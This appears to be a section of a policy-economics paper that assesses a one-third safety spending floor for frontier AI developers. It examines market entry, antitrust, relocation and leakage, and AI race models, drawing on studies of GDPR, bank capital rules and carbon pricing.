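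Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established companies often shape regulation to serve themselves, a problem now called regulatory capture. Under a safety spending floor, they would most likely try to influence what counts as safety work. If monitoring customers' use of a model counted, for instance, a developer with a billion users could meet much of its requirement that way, while a newcomer with no customers would have to fund research instead. Established developers would also supply many of the experts a regulator consulted about what should count.

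### Testing is cheap, but a third of the budget is not

Critics in 2026 focused mostly on licensing. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, responds to reports that the White House might require government approval for new models. Lyons argues that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost of approval much more easily than startups. He adds that licensing pushes companies to standardize their products, which leaves them fewer ways to compete. He would rely instead on developers' own testing and on lawsuits over actual harm.

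The first of these objections applies to a safety spending floor, perhaps more strongly because the sums are larger. The second applies only weakly, because a spending floor does not prescribe what a model must be like or require a developer to get permission to release it.

Other critics are more concerned with who writes the rules. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian company that develops AI models for businesses, says a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of making AI safe (Winnipeg Free Press, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, 2026). He also disputed predictions of doom at a conference that week (Kervin, *AI companies need to show their work*, 2026). Noah wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it (*There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026). Neither position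 implies that a spending floor would be bad for competition, since a legislature could set one against the wishes of the largest developers.

The usual reply to the cost argument is that safety testing costs far less than training. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimates that a high-quality set of tests before release costs about $235,000, which is 0.12 percent of the estimated $191 million it cost to train Google's Gemini and 0.3 percent of the $78 million for GPT-4. Wilson concludes that testing is too cheap to slow innovation or concentrate the market, and that training costs, rather than testing costs, keep companies out.

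The reply fails if developers must spend a third of their budgets on safety. A developer that spent $191 million on capability work would owe $95.5 million of safety work, about 400 times Wilson's $235,000 figure for testing. Even if proper testing cost a hundred times as much as she assumed, it would make up only about a quarter of the required amount. The gap also widens as models become more expensive. For a $1 billion training run, $235,000 of tests would be about 0.02 percent of the cost, whereas the floor would still add 50 percent.

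Her point about training costs still holds, however. In the entry calculation, capability work makes up two thirds of the newcomer's spending even under the floor, and the market had already narrowed to about five leading developers without a floor.

### Entry after Europe's data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, is probably the best-studied recent case of a costly rule in a technology market. It limits how companies may collect and use personal data, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. Two studies found that smaller and newer suppliers fared worse afterwards.

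*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside vendors they used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook gained share relative to other vendors. The overall drop in vendor use and rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, although an effect persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

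Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found a bigger effect on entry, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store because of GDPR, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the lost apps would have found few users anyway, but developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so fewer attempts also mean fewer successes. Janssen and colleagues estimate from a model of the market that the law reduces the value users get from apps by about a third in the long run.

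Websites dropped small vendors partly because a website could itself be liable for what its vendors did with data, and a well-known vendor seemed safer. A safety spending floor creates no such liability for AI developers' customers, so it gives them no similar reason to prefer a large developer. The floor therefore seems unlikely to increase concentration in this way.

The app study is a closer comparison because the mechanism is the cost of entry. An app that took $5,000 to build might have needed another $2,500 of work to comply, the same proportion as the floor adds to capability spending. But compliance costs much the same however small the app is, and many app developers are hobbyists who expect to earn little or nothing, so a small cost is enough to make them give up. Investors would not consider a $20 billion project unless they already thought it likely to be worth far more than it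 costs.

App markets and frontier AI differ even more in their number of entrants. With millions of apps, a halving of entry is easy to detect. At the frontier, one new developer every year or two would be a lot, so a spending floor could deter half of all newcomers without anyone being able to tell from the data for a decade. The European studies therefore support the claim that costly rules reduce entry, but they provide almost no evidence about the size of the effect in frontier AI.

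### A share set by agreement instead of law

Developers could also agree among themselves to spend a third of their research budgets on safety. Unlike a statute, such an agreement would raise a legal problem in the United States under the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts generally treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal, whatever their benefits. For most other agreements, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

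Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies antitrust law to several ways of pausing AI development. A developer that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, but developers that sign a contract to pause run considerable risk, because a court may treat the contract as a plain restriction of output. If they instead agree to pause whenever a common auditor finds a dangerous model at any of them, they have a better argument that the court should fully weigh the agreement's benefits and harms, though one company's failed test still holds back another's product. Pausing because a law requires it does not violate antitrust law.

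An agreed safety share would probably fall between the contract and the common auditor. It doesn't limit how many models a company may release. But developers that promise to spend at least a third of their budgets on safety can spend no more than two thirds on capabilities, which restrains the research on which they compete. A promise to spend a fixed sum, such as $2 billion a year each, would be easier to defend because it leaves capability work unlimited. Policing either agreement could require rivals to exchange budget details, and Felstead treats sharing sensitive information as a separate antitrust concern. If rivals also agreed not to undercut one another's prices so that they could afford the safety work, a court could treat that agreement as price fixing whatever its purpose.

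A September 2026 lawsuit may test some of this. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed with it. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

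The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement. Felstead notes that courts have not treated companies as conspirators merely because they acted alike while watching one another. Amodei had seen the legal risk and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety discussions. Sam Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin safety work.

Even these plaintiffs leave room for a safety floor. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they do not object if a company chooses to slow down, or if the companies ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. American courts have long protected such requests, even when the companies hope the law will hurt their competitors. One of the leading cases, *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), came out of the same coal dispute that Williamson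 studied. The Supreme Court held that the union and the large coal companies could lawfully lobby the government for a higher minimum wage at companies selling coal to a federal agency. It also held that a union could lose its antitrust protection by agreeing with some employers to impose a wage on others.

The private agreement would be better for newcomers than a law because it would bind only the companies that signed it. If the signers cut their capability work by 27 percent, an outsider could match their reduced effort for $14.7 billion and would need $16.1 billion in total, including the safety work it chose to do. Under a law, it would need $30 billion if its rivals did not cut their capability work. The signers could try to remove the outsider's advantage by persuading cloud companies not to rent chips to outsiders, but such a boycott would expose them to much greater antitrust risk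 than the agreement itself.

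## Moving work to places without the rule

A safety floor would discourage capability work only where the law applies, and some of that work would be done elsewhere instead. Economists call this leakage. In the earlier example, a one-third floor cut a developer's capability work from 50 units to 36.7. If that led companies or laboratories not covered by the law to do 4.4 units of extra work, leakage would be one third, and capability work worldwide would fall by 8.9 units instead of 13.3.

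### What can move

| Route | What moves | Main cost | What holds it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the company | Legal seat, top management | Legal work, taxes on leaving | Investors, stock listing, tax law |
| Moving research teams | Researchers and their families | Staff who refuse to go, months of disruption | Visas, homes, nearby employers |
| Renting compute abroad | Training runs and experiments | New contracts, weaker security | Scarce chips and power, export controls |
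| Using an affiliate or contractor | Contracts and account entries | Lawyers and accountants | Auditors, group accounts |
| Losing sales to uncovered companies | Customers | Lost revenue | Better models, the trouble of switching |

Moving a company's legal seat is mostly paperwork, but it avoids the rule only if the rule depends on where a company is registered. American tax law already disregards many such moves. If the old shareholders still own at least 80 percent of the new foreign parent, the company generally pays tax as if it were American. A safety law could use the same test.

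Research teams are much harder to move. Many researchers would refuse to go, and rivals that stayed would hire them. The government might also restrict what the company could take with it. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, the US government issued an export-control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Under a similar order, a developer with a new laboratory abroad could not let its foreign staff use its best models.

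A developer can move its compute abroad without moving its researchers, who can start a training run on another continent as easily as one nearby. If a law based the spending requirement on chips inside the country, the developer could lower its requirement by renting chips outside. Shortages of chips and electricity, contracts signed years ahead, and American export controls on advanced chips limit this in the short run. But if a developer's compute doubles every six months, three quarters of what it will use a year from now is not yet running, so it can shift most of its compute by building its next data centers elsewhere.

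Moving work to an affiliate or contractor is probably the cheapest way to avoid the rule. The specialized developer in the earlier examples spends $4.9 billion a year on capability work and $0.5 billion on safety. If a separate company not covered by the law took over $3.9 billion of the capability work and licensed the resulting models back, the developer's own capability work would fall to $1 billion. Its existing $0.5 billion of safety work would then be a third of its research budget, even though no staff had relocated and the developer had added no safety work.

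Even if no developer moves any work, some customers switch to a foreign company, or to a small domestic one below the law's threshold, when covered developers raise prices or fall behind. If $1 billion of revenue moves to a company that spends half its revenue on research, about $500 million of research spending moves with it. But the new supplier can expand only as fast as it gets chips, so for a year or two it may have to raise its prices instead of doing more work.

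### When moving pays

A developer gains by moving its research out of a country if

S > M/T + a × G

where S is what the floor costs it each year, M is the one-time cost of moving, T is the number of years it expects to benefit, a is the share of its sales that it gives up by leaving, and G is its yearly revenue minus the cost of serving customers.

To keep all its capability work under a one-third floor, the specialized developer would have to add $1.95 billion of safety work to its $5.4 billion research budget. If the company values that work at about half its cost, S is about $1 billion. If moving costs $2 billion, twice what the developer pays its researchers in a year, and it expects to benefit for four years, the move costs $500 million a year, ignoring interest. The developer has $11 billion of revenue and spends $3.6 billion on compute to serve customers, so G is $7.4 billion.

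| What the law covers | Floor avoided | Moving | Customers lost | Yearly gain from moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only research done in the country | $1.0 billion | $0.5 billion | none | $0.5 billion |
| Research or sales, in a country with 60% of sales | $1.0 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.4 billion | −$3.9 billion |
| Research or sales, in a state with 8% of sales | $1.0 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.6 billion | −$0.1 billion |

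The developer would leave a country that regulated only the research done there, because it could keep selling to the same customers from abroad. If the law also covered anyone who sold there, the developer would profit from leaving only if the country provided less than about 7 percent of its sales. That threshold rises to about 20 percent if the required safety work is worth nothing to the developer.

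The last row roughly describes California. The state makes up about a seventh of the American economy, so a developer with 60 percent of its sales in the United States might have 8 percent in California, which is close to the break-even point. Under a federal floor, the same developer would be far from that point because all of its American sales would count.

Delay may deter a move more than expense does. With a fixed research budget, the floor would delay this developer by at most 2.7 months, while moving its research teams could easily delay it by three. A developer mainly worried about losing the race would then do better to stay and comply.

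The financial incentive to move research abroad grows with a developer's budget. If a developer's research spending quadrupled in a year, the floor would cost it four times as much, while the cost of moving its staff would rise only with their number and pay. A floor that covered only research done in the country would therefore become harder to sustain every year. One that also covered sales there would be easier to sustain, because the revenue at stake would be growing too.

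### Research tax credits in American states

Minnesota introduced a tax credit for research in 1982, and by 2006, 32 states had one. In *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (2009), the economist Daniel Wilson used these credits to test whether research moves to states where it costs less. He compared company-funded research in each state from 1981 to 2004 with its after-tax cost there and with the average cost in other states, weighted toward nearby ones. He controlled for lasting differences between states, such as the education of their workers.

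The credits attracted research, nearly all of it from other states. When a state raised its effective credit by one percentage point, research there grew by 3 to 4 percent in the long run, and it fell by about as much when the other states raised theirs by a point. The long-run elasticity of a state's research was about −2.5 for its own cost and +2.5 for the cost elsewhere, so a change that applied everywhere had almost no effect on the national total. Much of the response came quickly, as the short-run elasticity for a state's own cost was about −1.5.

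These estimates may overstate how much capability work a floor in a single state would drive out, because the state credits, like the national ones, changed the cost of research far less than the floor would. A company might shift its next few hires to a cheaper state for a small saving but balk at moving half its researchers for a large one. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the floor would do almost nothing to slow AI. In the earlier example, the floor raised the cost of capability work by 36 percent. At an elasticity of 2.5, that would cut capability work in the state by 54 percent, and nearly all of the lost work would reappear in other states.

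The credits' effect on total national research is unclear, though the evidence that they moved research between states is stronger. The national studies described earlier put the elasticity at about one. Wilson's most precise estimates rule that out, but they rely on a steady time trend and national output to account for events that affected every state at once. When he instead controlled for each year separately, the net effect became so uncertain that an elasticity of one was well within the range.

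Moving between states is also unusually easy. A researcher who moves from California to Texas needs no visa and keeps the same currency, the same courts and often the same employer. Wilson leaves open how easily research moves between countries, but he thinks large multinationals, which do most American research, could shift it fairly easily.

### British banks and their foreign neighbors

Between 1998 and 2007 British regulators set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, ranging from 8 to 23 percent, and often changed it. The rule covered British-owned banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not the British branches of foreign banks, which answered to regulators in their home countries. Those branches lent to many of the same kinds of British businesses as the covered banks. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, compared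 lending by 104 covered banks and 173 branches.

Raising a covered bank's capital requirement from 10 to 11 percent reduced its lending by about 7 percent. The banks seem to have met the higher requirement by lending less rather than by raising more capital. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be cutting capability research rather than finding new money for safety.

The foreign branches then filled part of the gap. For every 1 percent the rule cut from covered banks' lending growth, branches lending to the same industries increased theirs by 3 percent. The average branch lent about a fifteenth as much as the average covered bank, but there were more branches. From these figures, Aiyar and colleagues estimate leakage of 32.9 percent. They consider this a lower bound because borrowers could also turn to banks abroad or to the bond market.

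Preliminary results pointed to a stronger effect within banking groups than between unrelated banks. Some foreign banks had both a covered subsidiary and an uncovered branch in Britain. When the subsidiary's requirement rose, these groups appeared to shift loans to the branch. An AI developer could likewise shift work to an affiliate that the law didn't cover.

This is the best comparison for a national floor. The rule set a ratio, as a safety floor would, and leakage could occur without anyone moving because the uncovered lenders were already in London, serving the same market under another country's rules. Foreign AI companies that sell over the internet are in much the same position. The tax-credit study is a better comparison for a floor in a single state, because it measures how research itself moves across borders that do little to slow it.

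The one-third figure should not be applied to AI. A loan from a foreign branch is as good as any other, and the branch can make it as soon as it has the money. A company behind the frontier cannot supply a frontier model until it catches up, which requires scarce chips. Leakage would probably be lower than a third for the most advanced work, at least at first, and could be higher for ordinary uses that an older or cheaper model handles well. Aiyar and colleagues also warn against applying their number to other countries, since it depends on how large the uncovered lenders are.

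### What happened under carbon prices

Companies that pay for their carbon emissions have long warned that production will move to countries where emissions are free. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies of schemes that cap emissions and let companies trade permits. It separated forecasts made with economic models from measurements of what companies did afterwards, and the two differ greatly.

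The models predict leakage of 27 percent on average, with estimates ranging from −8 to 90 percent. By contrast, three studies that measured effects on international trade found an average close to zero, as did four studies of companies that could shift emissions between their own sites. But four studies of investment found a clear effect: companies subject to a carbon price put more of their new investment into places without one. The effect was stronger in industries that could relocate easily or needed less capital.

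The effect on trade was small partly because the European Union gave exposed industries many of their permits free. The results therefore show how companies behave when a government shields them from much of the cost. A safety floor without similar relief would put more pressure on companies to leave.

Existing factories mostly stayed where they were, while new ones were built elsewhere. This kind of leakage takes a long time to matter in heavy industry, where a plant may last for decades, but it could matter within a year in AI, because most of the chips a developer will be using by then have not been installed yet. Data center capacity may therefore shift elsewhere even if existing data centers stay where they are.

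The carbon studies also help explain where leakage is worst. Companies in China's regional pilot schemes moved emissions to sister companies outside the schemes, although the carbon price averaged only about $5 a tonne. Studies of multinationals in the European scheme found no clear sign of such shifts. In the United States, power companies under regional schemes bought more electricity from plants just outside the region. Compute, like electricity, can be supplied from another state, so a floor measured on chips within a single state could leak in the same way.

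Wider coverage reduces leakage more than any other measure in these models. Predicted leakage falls by about 4.7 percentage points for each additional 10 percent of world emissions that a scheme covers. Charging for the carbon in imports, or subsidizing domestic output, lowers leakage by about 9 points but doesn't eliminate it. In one reviewed study, predicted leakage through trade drops from 28 percent to 3 percent if China joins the European Union's efforts. Frontier AI has far fewer producers than steel or cement, so a few governments could cover nearly all of it if they agreed.

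### What AI developers threatened and what they did

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophes and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI warned in a letter that August that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". *California is eyeing legislation that would make AI firms ensure their systems* (Nguyễn, 2024) reported that the state's Chamber of Commerce had also said companies might leave. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* cited one person familiar with OpenAI's plans who said the company had put talks about expanding its San Francisco offices on hold.

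The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, pointed out that companies could not avoid the law by moving their offices, because it would apply to any company that did business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so the warnings that companies would leave were never tested.

A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties, publishing safety practices and reporting serious incidents, apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support the bill, while large business and technology groups opposed it.

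The companies then expanded in San Francisco. OpenAI subleased about 280,000 square feet in early 2026, bringing its total there to more than a million, according to The Real Deal (2026), a property news site. In April the site reported that Anthropic had roughly a million square feet in the city, though it did not yet occupy all of it. By August AI companies occupied 8.5 million square feet, about a tenth of the city's office space, according to Allwork.Space's *AI Companies Now Account For 10% Of San Francisco’s Office Space* (2026).

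In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the coming AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. The act became law in 2024. In December 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were both looking for more office space in Dublin, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025). Anthropic wanted around 25,000 square feet, a small fraction of what it has in San Francisco, so its search is better evidence of plans to sell in Europe than of plans to do research there.

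These episodes are a good reason to discount threats to leave over a disclosure law, but they are much weaker evidence about a spending floor of one third. If SB 53 cost a developer as much as the $30 million a year assumed earlier for a list of duties, a floor would cost the specialized developer 65 times as much. OpenAI's warning about SB 1047 looks exaggerated for that bill, but it might be accurate for a floor that applied only in California.

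Companies have been more willing to withhold products than to relocate. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models for text and images in the European Union because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its complaint was mainly about data protection rather than the AI Act. Withholding a product is cheap and easy to reverse, and disappointed customers put pressure on the regulator.

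### Tying the duty to sales

The most direct remedy is to apply the floor to every developer that sells in the market, as Wiener described. This would replace the situation in the first row of the relocation table with the one in the second. It would also cover foreign companies, so covered developers would lose fewer customers to rivals without the extra cost. The European Union's AI Act already works this way. CSIS points out that developers that market their models in the EU must control for more kinds of risk than those that operate only in the United States.

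How well the remedy works depends on the size of the market. A foreign developer that does no research in the country has no moving costs, so it would stop selling there if the floor cost more than its customers there were worth. For a company with the specialized developer's budget, that happens when the market provides less than about 13 percent of its sales. Most large developers would likely keep selling in the United States and the European Union, but probably not in a small country, whose residents would lose access to some models.

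Open-weight models are the largest gap in a rule tied to sales. Anyone can download one for free, so its developer may have no sales in the market that would trigger the rule. A regulator could require cloud companies to offer only models whose developers meet the spending floor, but users could still run other models on their own machines. The rule also would not cover a foreign developer that sold nothing and kept its best model for its own use.

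An American state faces legal limits that a national government doesn't. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even if farmers raised them in other states. The ruling supports duties tied to sales. But requiring a company to spend a fixed share of its worldwide research budget on safety would regulate much more than the product sold in California, and a court might find that it burdened business elsewhere too heavily. The federal government may also challenge the requirement, as President Trump ordered the creation of a task force in December 2025 to fight state AI laws in court.

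### Counting the worldwide budget

A spending requirement tied to sales achieves little if the developer can shrink the base used to calculate it. The law therefore has to treat a corporate group as one company, as with an exemption for small developers, and include the group's research abroad. The calculation would then include the $3.9 billion that the specialized developer moved to an affiliate, as well as experiments on rented chips in another country.

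Listed companies already prepare accounts that combine all the businesses they control, and an auditor could start from these. Research spending is harder to attribute when a developer works closely with a company it does not control. For example, a cloud provider might train a model at its own expense and license it to the developer. A rule that counts research toward whoever pays for it would cover work done by an ordinary contractor, but it would miss this arrangement unless the law treated part of the licence fee as research spending.

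Requirements based on a developer's worldwide budget can also add up across countries. If two countries each required a developer to spend a third of its worldwide research budget on safety, and each counted only safety work done within its borders, the developer would have to spend two thirds of that budget on safety. A third such country would leave nothing for capability work. Governments that want jobs for local researchers might well count only local work.

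Each country could instead apply the floor only to a share of the company's research budget equal to its share of the company's sales. With a one-third floor, a country that accounts for 60 percent of sales would require a fifth of the whole budget to go to safety. This prevents double counting, but it weakens the floor until most other countries have one too.

### Recognition between countries

Banking regulators dealt with lending shifting to foreign branches by applying each other's rules. Under Basel III, a country can raise the capital its banks must hold during a lending boom. Regulators in other member countries then require their own banks to hold the same extra capital against loans to that country, up to an agreed limit. A foreign branch therefore no longer gains an advantage from answering to a regulator at home. Aiyar and colleagues treat their results as support for this arrangement.

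The method would be hard to apply to AI. Regulators can tell whose rule applies to a loan because it has one borrower in one country, but a single training run produces a model for customers everywhere, and the research behind it can't be divided by country. Countries would need either a common share or a formula based on sales. If each simply accepted the minimum share set by a developer's home country, developers would have a reason to base themselves where the minimum is low.

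Governments are a long way from agreeing on a common share, although they have moved closer on other duties. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including state bills, the European code of practice and the companies' own commitments, and found four duties in all of them: a safety plan, its publication, an assessment of risks and measures to reduce them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. A developer that moved from California to avoid publishing a safety plan would have fewer places to go than in 2024. But none of these frameworks sets a spending share, and they differ on outside evaluation. Illinois requires it, California leaves it to the developer, and the European code requires it with exceptions. Countries that do not audit developers in comparable ways would have little reason to trust each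 other's figures for safety spending.

The first Basel agreement, in 1988, succeeded partly because negotiators set the minimum capital ratios close to what banks already held, so most could comply without raising much new capital. A one-third floor on safety spending would be far above the 6 percent that Anthropic reported. Negotiators who followed the Basel precedent would start near 6 to 10 percent, where developers would gain much less by leaving, and raise the floor once enough countries had joined.

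## Whether a safety floor slows the race

Developers covered by a safety floor still compete with one another. Racing means developing faster than they would jointly choose, because each fears losing to the others. A floor makes capability work more expensive, which should slow the race a little, but it also makes the race less dangerous, which gives developers less reason to hold back.

### Two ways to go faster

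Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so a team wins if its skill minus its care is the highest. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of care.

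Suppose one team has a skill level of 0.9 and a care level of 0.6, while another has a skill level of 0.7 and a care level of 0.2. Each team's score is its skill minus its care, so the less skilled team wins by 0.5 to 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Because the winner gets the prize but everyone shares the disaster, each team takes less care than the teams would choose together.

A floor works well in this model because a team can speed up only by cutting care, and the floor limits how far it can cut. If the law required both teams to maintain a care level of at least 0.6, the more skilled team would win by 0.3 to 0.1, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40 percent. Neither team would fall behind by meeting the floor, because its rival would have to meet it too.

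A developer subject to a safety floor can still speed up its capability work by moving compute away from customers, buying more chips or hiring more researchers. The floor also does not reduce the reward for arriving first.

### A race between three developers

In the paper on prizes and shared hazard, Gan models a race in which developers can divert compute from customers to capability work. Three identical developers each choose a fixed fraction of their compute for capability work over the period described earlier, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Safety research gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest. More capability work lets a developer finish sooner, according to the earlier equation for the pace of research, but leaves less time for safety research before each new capability arrives.

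A catastrophe at any of the three ruins all of them. If there is none, each keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize Π, which stands for commercial leadership. The payoff to a developer is

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens. H is the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up, and a 75 percent risk of catastrophe corresponds to an H of 1.39. The second factor discounts later income, where T is the finishing date in months and r is the discount rate, 0.25 percent a month. The last factor is what the developer expects to own, where p is its chance of winning the prize.

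A developer's chance of winning the prize depends on who finishes first and by how much. Each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan's κ is 0.075, so a month's lead multiplies the odds by 1.08 and a year's lead by 2.5. With two rivals who finish at the same time, a developer that finished a year earlier would have a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three finished together.

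Now suppose a developer considers finishing one month earlier. Let V be the amount by which a month's delay at all the developers would lower the cumulative hazard, and let N be the number of developers. Each developer's work causes 1/N of the danger, so speeding up alone adds only V/N to the hazard. In return, the developer gains r from earlier income and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning, where π is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake. It keeps speeding up until the cost equals the gain. Multiplying both by N gives the racing condition:

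V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three developers and a prize worth half of the total stake, the right side is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. A racing developer therefore slows down by a month only if a month's delay by every developer would cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083.

If the three developers chose a common pace, one of them would still win the prize, and together they would take all of the danger into account. They would accept a month's delay for a 0.25 percent cut in risk, 1/33 of the cut they would require when racing. In the model, they would put 0.06 percent of their compute into capability work, take 69 months to reach the prize and face a 6 percent risk of catastrophe. When racing, they put in 50 percent, take 18 months and face a 75 percent risk.

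Developers race both because the prize depends on speed and because each does not count all the danger from its own work. If the prize no longer depended on speed, they would put 0.33 percent of their compute into capability work, and the risk would be 12 percent. If they still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own work, they would put in 3.1 percent, and the risk would be 33 percent.

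A safety floor leaves every term on the right side of the racing condition unchanged, so it can affect the pace only by changing V. Gan makes this argument about the White House accord of September 2026, which commits developers to safety audits but does not limit their pace.

### Safer and faster at once

Gan recalculates the race with every developer required to spend a larger share of its budget on safety. The columns for customers and for time come from the same formulas.

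| Safety share of all compute | Capability work | Left for customers | Time to finish | Risk when racing | Risk under a common limit on capability work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 18.0 months | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 31% | 17.1 months | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | none | 15.8 months | 54% | 4% |

Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent shortens the race by two months. More safety research lowers all later danger, including the part that a month's delay would have removed. V therefore drops below 8.3 percent at the old pace, and developers speed up until V returns to that level or, as happens at a 25 percent share, they run out of compute.

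The floor still makes everyone safer in this model. If the developers had kept capability work at 50 percent, as in the customer-funded example, the risk would have fallen to 46 percent, so the faster race undoes about a quarter of the gain. Gan finds a similar loss, of 26 to 34 percent, when safety research becomes more productive but its amount isn't raised directly. Sam Peltzman made the same argument about cars in 1975, claiming that drivers respond to safety equipment by driving less carefully.

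Gan's table stops at a safety share of 25 percent. If a third of all compute went to safety research, then by the same formulas the other two thirds would go to capability work, again leaving none for customers. The developers would finish after 16.4 months, with a risk of 44 percent.

### Why the speed-up is probably exaggerated

No real developer would stop serving customers altogether. Developers in the model do so because their payoff doesn't include what customers pay, so it doesn't fall when they take compute away from customers.

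Developers also have little incentive to go that far. Suppose that, under a 25 percent safety share, two developers put all their remaining compute into capability work, while a third keeps 50 percent on capability work and 25 percent on serving customers. The third finishes 2.2 months later. By Gan's formulas, that reduces the expected value of its stake by about 1 percent, because the lower risk of catastrophe almost offsets its worse odds of winning. If the stake were worth $1 trillion, the loss would be about $10 billion. Anthropic took in more than that in the first half of 2026, so placing even a modest value on serving customers would stop most of the speed-up.

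The missing revenue also means that a developer free to choose its own safety share would move its customers' compute into safety research without any law, since that would make its prize more secure for free. Gan fixes the safety share to rule this out. The game can therefore model how developers might react to a floor, but not why they would need one.

In the model, only fear of catastrophe keeps developers from putting every spare chip into capability work, which is probably not true of real developers. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent instead of 75, a month's delay would be worth 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent that developers would demand even if there were no prize, so they would race at full speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk from AI at 5 to 10 percent. If the people who run AI companies hold similar views, something other than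 fear must be keeping capability work to about half of compute, and income from customers is the obvious candidate. In that case, making the race safer would hardly change their pace.

In that case, the implicit tax would matter more than the reduced danger. At an elasticity of one, a one-third floor on research would lengthen the 18-month period by 1.8 months. In the race model, putting a third of all compute into safety shortens it by 1.6 months. For developers that value their customers, the actual effect is probably closer to the 1.8-month delay, but neither figure is large.

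How strongly the prize depends on speed, κ, is also uncertain. Gan chose κ so that racing developers would put 50 percent of their compute into capability work, so that figure is an assumption rather than a result. With κ half as large, they put in 8 percent and take 29 months. With κ twice as large, they put in the maximum of 95 percent. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ gives 50 percent, because each month at a dangerous level then adds so much risk that rushing through looks safer.

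The comparison with a 4 percent risk also overstates the benefit of any common limit a government is likely to adopt, because a risk that low requires years of near-standstill. If the developers could delay their finish by at most 12 months, the best common limit in Gan's model would hold capability work to 7.7 percent of compute. With safety research still at 5 percent, the risk would be 47 percent, about the same as with a 25 percent safety share and no change in pace.

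### What other race models imply

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study developers that divide their spending between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. They find that more expensive compute makes identical developers safer only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. Otherwise, the higher price reduces safety more than performance. A safety floor avoids this problem because it raises only the price of performance.

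They also examine subsidies to a single developer. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as a government wants, because the subsidized developer gets so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead. But helping a developer that is only slightly more careful or productive than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely, since it can narrow the gap between them and intensify the race. This suggests that a safety floor that hurts the leader more than its followers could produce a closer race with more rushing.

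*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies an industry with a fixed pool of resources. According to Gan, it finds that dividing the pool among more companies shifts resources from safety toward speed. A safety floor should work better in that setting than in Gan's own model, because if resources can go only to speed or safety, requiring a minimum for safety also limits how much can go to speed.

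Much of the disagreement about floors is over whether developers must give up speed to improve safety. If they must, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a floor slows them, but it may not if they can also raise money for safety from customers or investors.

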